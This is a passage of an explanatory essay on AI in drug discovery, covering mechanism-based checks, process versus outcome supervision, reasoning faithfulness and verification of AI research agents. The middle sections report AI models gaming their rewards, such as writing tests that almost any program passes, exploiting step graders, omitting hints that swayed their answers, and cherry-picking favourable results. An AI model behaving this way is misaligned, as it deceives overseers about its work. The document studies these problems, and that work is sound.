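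Making the starting odds explicit removes much of the disagreement. By the earlier calculation, a successful trial multiplies a drug's odds of working by 36. If a claim starts with a one-in-1,000 chance of being true because no known mechanism could produce the effect, one successful trial raises that chance to only 3.5%. Two raise it to 56% and three to 98%, as long as the trials don't share a flaw. Enough good trials can therefore establish that an unexplained treatment works, as London says. But with only one or two trials, a plausible mechanism makes a big difference to how much anyone should believe them.

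It is also hard to ignore mechanism when treating people unlike those in the trial. CAST enrolled patients who had recently had heart attacks. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, criticizes doctors for then avoiding flecainide in many other heart conditions without direct evidence that it was dangerous there. CAST can't settle whether it is, so someone has to judge whether whatever made the drug deadly after a heart attack is also present in, say, an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

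### Stopping a drug and approving one

CAST and torcetrapib are strong evidence against approving drugs because of their mechanism, but much weaker evidence against using mechanistic checks earlier on. Torcetrapib and the drugs tested in CAST would have passed a check on whether they acted as intended, then gone into the large trials that revealed their harms. The check would have done no harm as long as nobody treated it as a substitute for the trial.

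The hypothetical check in the section on selection passed 27 good drugs and 35 useless ones out of 100 candidates. If regulators approved drugs on that check alone, more than half of them would be useless. If the company instead put those 62 drugs through a trial that passes 80% of good drugs and 5% of useless ones, about 22 good drugs and two useless ones would pass.

A company that uses a check to stop drugs risks rejecting a good one. Fleming and Powers describe a trial of interferon in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited condition in which immune cells can't kill certain bacteria. The researchers had seriously considered judging the drug by whether it improved bacterial killing. The drug had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, but it reduced serious infections by 70%. A company that had required improved bacterial killing before continuing would have abandoned a very effective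 treatment because its theory of how the drug worked was wrong.

Some checks are therefore safer grounds for stopping development than others. If almost none of a drug reaches the diseased tissue, it is unlikely to help, whichever theory of how it works is right. If it reaches the tissue but doesn't change a marker as the theory predicts, the theory may be wrong, and a cautious company would investigate before dropping the drug. This caution matters more when an opaque ranking produced the target, because the explanation biologists attach to it afterwards may have little to do with why the drug works, as probably happened with baricitinib.

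An investigation should also cover a drug's unintended effects. Before the large trial of torcetrapib began, smaller trials had shown that the drug raised blood pressure. That was a good reason to look for other unintended effects and to watch closely for deaths, even though blood pressure turned out not to explain the deaths that occurred.

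## Experiments on inspecting an AI's reasoning as well as its results

When software picks a drug target, biologists usually explain the choice afterwards. Some AI researchers would rather check each step of a system's reasoning before anyone acts on its answer. If that worked for drug design, a company could find some of a model's faults while its 60 designs were still in progress, without waiting for the trials.

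### The case for judging the steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the best-known argument for this approach in 2022 at Ought, a research group that was building an AI assistant for reviewing scientific papers. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, they contrast systems trained on final results with systems made of steps that people understand and can check one at a time.

People already trust some things because of the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, and they couldn't have launched a hundred telescopes to see how many failed. Archaeologists date the first stone tools from the age of the surrounding sediment, though they will never be able to check those dates against a known answer.

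One of Stuhlmüller and Byun's two main reasons for building AI systems this way is that outcome data is often missing or arrives very late. They list the long-term consequences of vaccines among the questions where this data is expensive or impossible to get, and inventing new toxic molecules among the tasks where it is easy to get. Testing a molecule on cells in a dish can show within days that it is poisonous, while showing that a medicine works may take ten years.

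The other reason is that a system trained to score well on a measurement will use any method that raises the score, including methods its designers would reject. A design model can hardly cheat a drug trial, but it can exploit flaws in the quicker measurements that developers train it on.

### What readable steps may cost

Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that precedent counts against their approach. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end on results replaced earlier structured systems. One reader who replied to the post expected any company that tried to keep its steps separate to face the same pressure to train end to end. Another worried that prescribing a process would limit a model's creativity. A third doubted that process makes complicated systems easier to predict, since thousands of lines of human-written code can also fail in ways nobody foresaw.

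Steven Byrnes develops the objection about how much work review takes in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He was answering a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, in which a reviewer judges a small sample of an AI's proposed actions before anyone carries them out, and the AI learns only from those judgements. Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. That might be an excellent question, but a reviewer who hasn't followed the whole design can't tell it from many others that sound equally sensible. To judge it properly, the reviewer might have to redo much of the project.

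A biologist reviewing an AI-proposed target is in a similar position. Many proteins have a plausible explanation linking them to lung scarring, and the reviewer has to recognise the few explanations that are true. A reviewer who approves only familiar reasoning will also reject some good targets that nobody else would have thought of, and finding such targets is much of the reason for using AI.

Byrnes also points out that each readable step comes from a process nobody can read. He says it is "almost a shell game" to call a system "process-based" when it does its real thinking between the written steps. He accepts that Karnofsky's version would stop developers from accidentally rewarding an AI for harmful actions that happen to succeed. His estimate of the method's drawbacks assumes a kind of AI unlike today's language models, and he warns that it may not apply to them.

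In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a method of this kind at Google DeepMind. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any program could pass, for instance by making the right output the same every time. Its measured score was high even though its programs were poor.

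Under MONA, the model's reward for writing tests depended only on their immediate quality and an overseer's estimate of how useful they would be, not on how they affected later reward. This model scored lower on its own tests but much higher on a thorough set that the researchers had kept back. The cheating could return when the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes.

Applied to drugs, this method would reward a model for proposals that scientists expect to help patients, and never for trial results. The model could learn without waiting for the trials, but only as well as the scientists could forecast. A system trained this way won't learn harmful strategies that people can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it won't learn excellent ones either, and they don't recommend the method for current systems.

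### Right answers with faulty steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on school arithmetic. They trained some language models only on whether the final answer was right, and others to imitate full solutions written by people. Human raters then looked for mistakes in the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each model.

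| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, with a second model choosing the best of 96 attempts | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, with a second model choosing the best of 96 | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two methods would have seemed almost equally good to someone who looked only at the answers. One problem asks how many face masks a character uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. A model trained on final answers reasoned that "there are 2 days in a day" and still gave the correct answer, 12.

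The exact rates in the last column are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If only the errors that both raters saw are counted, the first two figures fall to 7.9% and 4.8%. If every error that either rater saw is counted, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%. The model trained on answers alone does worse either way.

Answers alone were more useful for training the second model, which scored the attempts. Uesato and colleagues trained it only on whether each attempt had ended in the right answer, yet its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. The lowest rate of faulty steps in the study, 3.4%, came from a model that first imitated human solutions and was then trained against a scorer of this kind. So outcome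 data can teach a model to check reasoning, at least where bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer.

About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. The team, at OpenAI, paid people to mark about 800,000 solution steps as good, bad or neutral, and trained a scoring model on the marks. For each test problem, a language model wrote many solutions and the scorer chose one, which was correct 78.2% of the time. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained scorer chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers.

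The two scorers had been trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical data, using their large scorer in place of the human markers. Judging steps still worked better than judging final answers, and its advantage grew as the number of solutions to choose from increased. This fits Scannell and Bosley's argument that screening more drug candidates helps more when the test is better.

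### Graders of steps can be fooled too

More recent experiments have treated the steps as another thing a model can learn to exploit. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small language model on the same kind of school arithmetic. It got 63.7% of answers right when they rewarded correct steps and 53.8% when they rewarded only correct answers. They write in their abstract that rewarding steps also made the reasoning more valid, but their results table shows the opposite. On 45 questions they examined closely, 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% of the answer-rewarded model's.

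With so few questions, that difference could be luck. But the step-rewarded model wrote much longer solutions, with repeated steps and contradictions, even though the researchers penalised excess length. Each correct calculation earned credit, whether or not the whole argument was coherent. A reward that put 90% of the weight on steps and 10% on the answer produced sound reasoning in 60% of cases, and that gap is too large to attribute to chance.

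Harder problems usually have no list of correct steps to compare with, so another model has to grade the reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such graders can be biased and badly calibrated, and that a model in training can learn to exploit them. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses fluent but wrong reasoning that earns high marks. It gives the most weight to whether the final answer is correct and uses the step scores mainly to rank wrong solutions against each other. That works in mathematics because the answer is available at once, but a company designing drugs would have to rely on the grader while it waited for trial results.

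In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model to find faults in mathematical proofs and score each proof. The model could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing the faults, so they trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults were real. With the second model's feedback, the average quality of the fault reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. A proof-writing model trained against the fault-finding model scored 118 out of 120 on a university competition where the best human entrant scored 90.

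A biology version of this could be useful. A reviewing model that rejects a target should have to point to a weakness in the evidence, and another model or a person could check that the weakness exists. But such a reviewer can only find faults in what is already known, and many targets fail because of something nobody knew.

A model that handles single steps well may still fail to put them together. *ProofGap* (2026) removed one step from each of 280 mathematical solutions and asked models to fill the gap with a computer-checked proof. Given eight attempts, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken, each filled 87.9% of the gaps. They completed only 21.4% and 13.9% of the full exercises, respectively. Someone who succeeds at each step 87.9% of the time would get through 12 independent steps about 21% of the time, so a high success rate on single steps can go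 with a low one on full exercises. Reviewers of a long argument for a drug target face the same problem, since a small chance of error at each step adds up.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

All these methods assess what the model writes down. If its answer depended on something else, a reviewer can approve every written step and still miss why the model chose that answer.

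Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is accurate by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. In an influential 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights are public. The clues included a user's stated opinion, a pattern in the layout and information that the model had supposedly obtained improperly. The clues changed a model's answer 10,276 times. The worst model acknowledged the clue in 39.7% of these cases and the best, a recent version from DeepSeek, in 89.9%. How developers had trained a model mattered more than its size. Young also searched for key words and found an acknowledgement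 in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a reviewer who reads only the final answers will miss most of the acknowledgements.

These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Planted clues are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them, for example by checking whether a model gave the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, with a different justification each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than older ones but still weren't entirely faithful.

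There is evidence that the problem is getting smaller. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning shrinks in the best and largest models, although earlier research had found that it grew with size. Written reasoning can also be useful when it is incomplete. It is worth knowing if a model's notes include a bad reason for choosing a target, even though the absence of one proves little.

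A drug company could run the hint test on its own systems. Suppose a language model recommends a protein and writes two pages on that protein's role in scarring. The company could add a few dozen irrelevant papers that mention another protein, then check whether the recommendation changes and, if so, whether the explanation mentions the added papers. The test would take an afternoon and need no patients, but it would show only whether the explanation omitted an influence on the recommendation. An explanation that reports every influence can still be wrong about the disease.

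### Why mathematics is weak evidence for medicine

Process supervision has its best results in mathematics, where researchers can check answers immediately and so could show that judging the steps leads to better answers. To show the same for drug targets, a company would need to compare targets chosen with and without a review of the reasoning. If the review raised the Phase 2 success rate from 30% to 40%, the comparison would need about 356 completed trials in each group, by the formula used earlier. Most of the results would arrive years after the company had to decide whether to use the method.

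The people who marked steps for Lightman and colleagues also had help that a biologist wouldn't have, because they could see the correct final answer, which sometimes cleared up their misunderstandings. The researchers also used the answers to choose which solutions to send for marking, picking ones that the scorer had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. This selection made the marks about 2.6 times as useful. For a new drug target, nobody can tell which convincing arguments are wrong until the trials are over.

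Mathematics also differs from medicine in that a proof with no faulty steps has a true conclusion. A drug can fail even when every statement in the case for it is correct, because the disease has another cause or the body compensates. VRG50635, for example, reached the nervous system as planned, but the patients did not improve. Expert markers would probably have approved the reasoning behind the heart drugs tested in CAST.

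Uesato and colleagues expected their results to generalise poorly beyond mathematics, because bad reasoning in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, while bad behaviour in other settings can improve the score. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) still lists it as an open question whether process supervision carries over to fields such as medicine and biology, where errors are harder to agree on.

For drug design, then, reviewing the AI's reasoning is most likely to catch errors that people can already recognise, such as a misread paper, a dataset used twice, or an animal study that began treatment much earlier in the disease than doctors could. Such errors are common enough to make the review worthwhile. It is much less likely to reveal that a well-argued target doesn't matter to the disease.

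### Antibiotics, where the laboratory can answer quickly

Antibiotic research is one of the best fields for testing an AI system's reasons against biology, because bacteria grow overnight. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Wong and colleagues measured whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether they harmed human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds.

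They then looked for the part of each promising molecule responsible for its score. Their algorithm removed atoms and bonds a few at a time and used the network to score what remained, to find a small fragment that still scored highly by itself. They called this fragment a rationale. If many high-scoring molecules shared one, it might define a new class of antibiotics.

The team bought and tested 283 compounds. Compounds with a shared rationale were overrepresented among those that killed the bacteria. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice.

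Finding the fragment explained the network's scores by identifying what it was responding to. The network could have been responding to something irrelevant, so testing compounds that contained the fragment checked the chemistry. Neither step showed how the compounds kill bacteria. The researchers investigated that separately and found that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity that bacteria maintain across their membranes. Explaining the network's scores could not have revealed this, because the network had never learned anything about membranes.

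Catacutan and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*, found the antibiotic enterololin by screening 10,747 molecules in the laboratory, then used AI to predict how it works. Enterololin kills *E. coli* and its relatives but spares most other gut bacteria. The AI model, DiffDock, predicts how a small molecule fits onto a protein. It identified LolCDE, a group of proteins that carries fatty proteins towards the bacterium's outer membrane, as the likely target.

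That was only a hypothesis, and there is good reason to distrust such predictions. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an independent assessment of newer models that predict the structure of a protein and its drug together. The models' accuracy depended strongly on how similar a case was to their training data, and they seemed largely to reproduce arrangements from that data. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an analysis of 74 receptor structures in which AlphaFold3 got the overall shape of the receptors right but often put the drug in the wrong place.

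The enterololin team tested the prediction by growing bacteria with the drug until resistant ones appeared, then reading their DNA. Most of the mutations were in two of the genes for LolCDE. This is strong evidence that the drug targets LolCDE, because bacteria commonly become resistant through changes in a drug's target. Jon Stokes, whose laboratory at McMaster University led the work, estimated that finding a mechanism can take two years and cost $2 million, and that this one took six months and cost $60,000.

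DiffDock is as opaque as any other large neural network, but nobody had to understand why it predicted LolCDE. The prediction was much more useful than a general explanation would have been, because it was specific enough that a laboratory could disprove it within months if it was wrong.

Antibiotics, however, are an unusually favourable case, because there is little doubt that the target matters to the disease. A drug that kills the bacteria causing an infection will probably help the patient if enough of it reaches the bacteria safely. For TNIK in lung scarring, the main doubt is whether the target matters to the disease, and a laboratory could confirm the mechanism completely without resolving that doubt. Even for antibiotics, safety and dose must still be checked in patients, and neither of these studies had reached that stage.

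### Reading the features inside protein models

Wong and colleagues worked out what their network responded to by changing its input. Other researchers look inside networks, usually protein language models, which learn from millions of protein sequences to predict missing amino acids, much as a chatbot learns to predict missing words. Companies use these models to design antibodies and enzymes.

A single unit in one of these networks often responds to several unrelated things. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the internal activity of the protein model ESM-2. The autoencoder describes that activity with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then compared each feature with a database of known proteins whose parts biologists have labelled.

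Up to 2,548 features in a single layer of the model matched a labelled concept, such as a binding site or a structural motif, together covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the original units in a layer had a clear match, covering 15 concepts. Some features also responded to parts of proteins that were unlabelled in the database but probably should have been labelled.

A match with the database is good evidence that the model has learned something biologists already know, but it doesn't establish that the model relies on the feature when it designs a protein. Researchers can test that by turning the feature up or down and seeing whether the output changes as expected, as Simon and Zou did in a few simple cases. Finding out whether the protein works still requires making and testing it.

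The features with no match may be more interesting, but they are much harder to assess. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) used features of this kind to predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat. Some of the most predictive features corresponded to known causes. For others, they could only suggest that the model had found an unknown mechanism. The model might equally have found a quirk of the training data, such as laboratories happening to study one family of proteins at high temperatures.

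This work could help a company find faults in the software that designs molecules. If a feature for toxic fragments stopped activating in a new version of a model, engineers would have a reason to check its recent designs. The work is less useful for choosing a target, because ESM-2 learned from protein sequences, which don't show what happens to patients when a drug blocks a protein.

### Producing results faster than anyone can check them

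Each of these checks takes people and laboratory time, while AI systems are producing more results that need checking. Mo calls the gap between scientific output and people's ability to verify it the **verification gap**. She estimates that it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years, extrapolating from the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. This is a weak forecast because it assumes that people's capacity to check results won't change.

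*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about current practice. It examined 24 working systems that carry out at least part of a research project by themselves, mostly in computer science. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Only 38% reported any method of checking whether a finding was new. Nine systems could run experiments and act on the results without help. Only one of those nine had a built-in independent check on its results, and it was older than the current generation of language models.

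The figures are rough because Ding and colleagues chose the sample by hand, and because two people coding the same system agreed less often about its autonomy than about what its developers had released. The figures also measure disclosure, and a system without public logs may still produce correct results.

The survey ranks formal proof first among ways of verifying a claim, followed by running the code and physical experiments, with human judgement and the opinions of other models near the bottom. A biologist's review of a target would rank low on this list, and a language model's review lower still. In one chemistry project from 2023, GPT-4 could not reliably tell its own correct results from flawed ones. Physical experiments can also mislead. Researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of new materials, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified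 them correctly.

Mo does not think people need to understand how an AI system arrives at an idea. She borrows a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between discovering a claim and justifying it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, and chemists accepted it because of the evidence that followed. On this view, an opaque system may propose any idea as long as people can trace the evidence for it. Doctors apply a similar standard to drugs that work through an unknown mechanism.

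In drug design, much of the justification for a proposal arrives years later. Until then, a record of what the system did can help, even if nobody can read its reasons. Mo cites a study that found four recurring faults in two automated research systems, including choosing favourable benchmarks and selecting good results after the fact. Reviewers could easily miss these faults in the finished papers and needed the logs and code to detect them.

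A drug company could keep similar records now. If it logged how many molecules or targets a model scored, and which ones the team discarded and why, a reviewer could estimate how much the winner's curse inflated the chosen candidate's score. If the company also logged which model version was used for each candidate, it could connect failures years later that would otherwise look unrelated.
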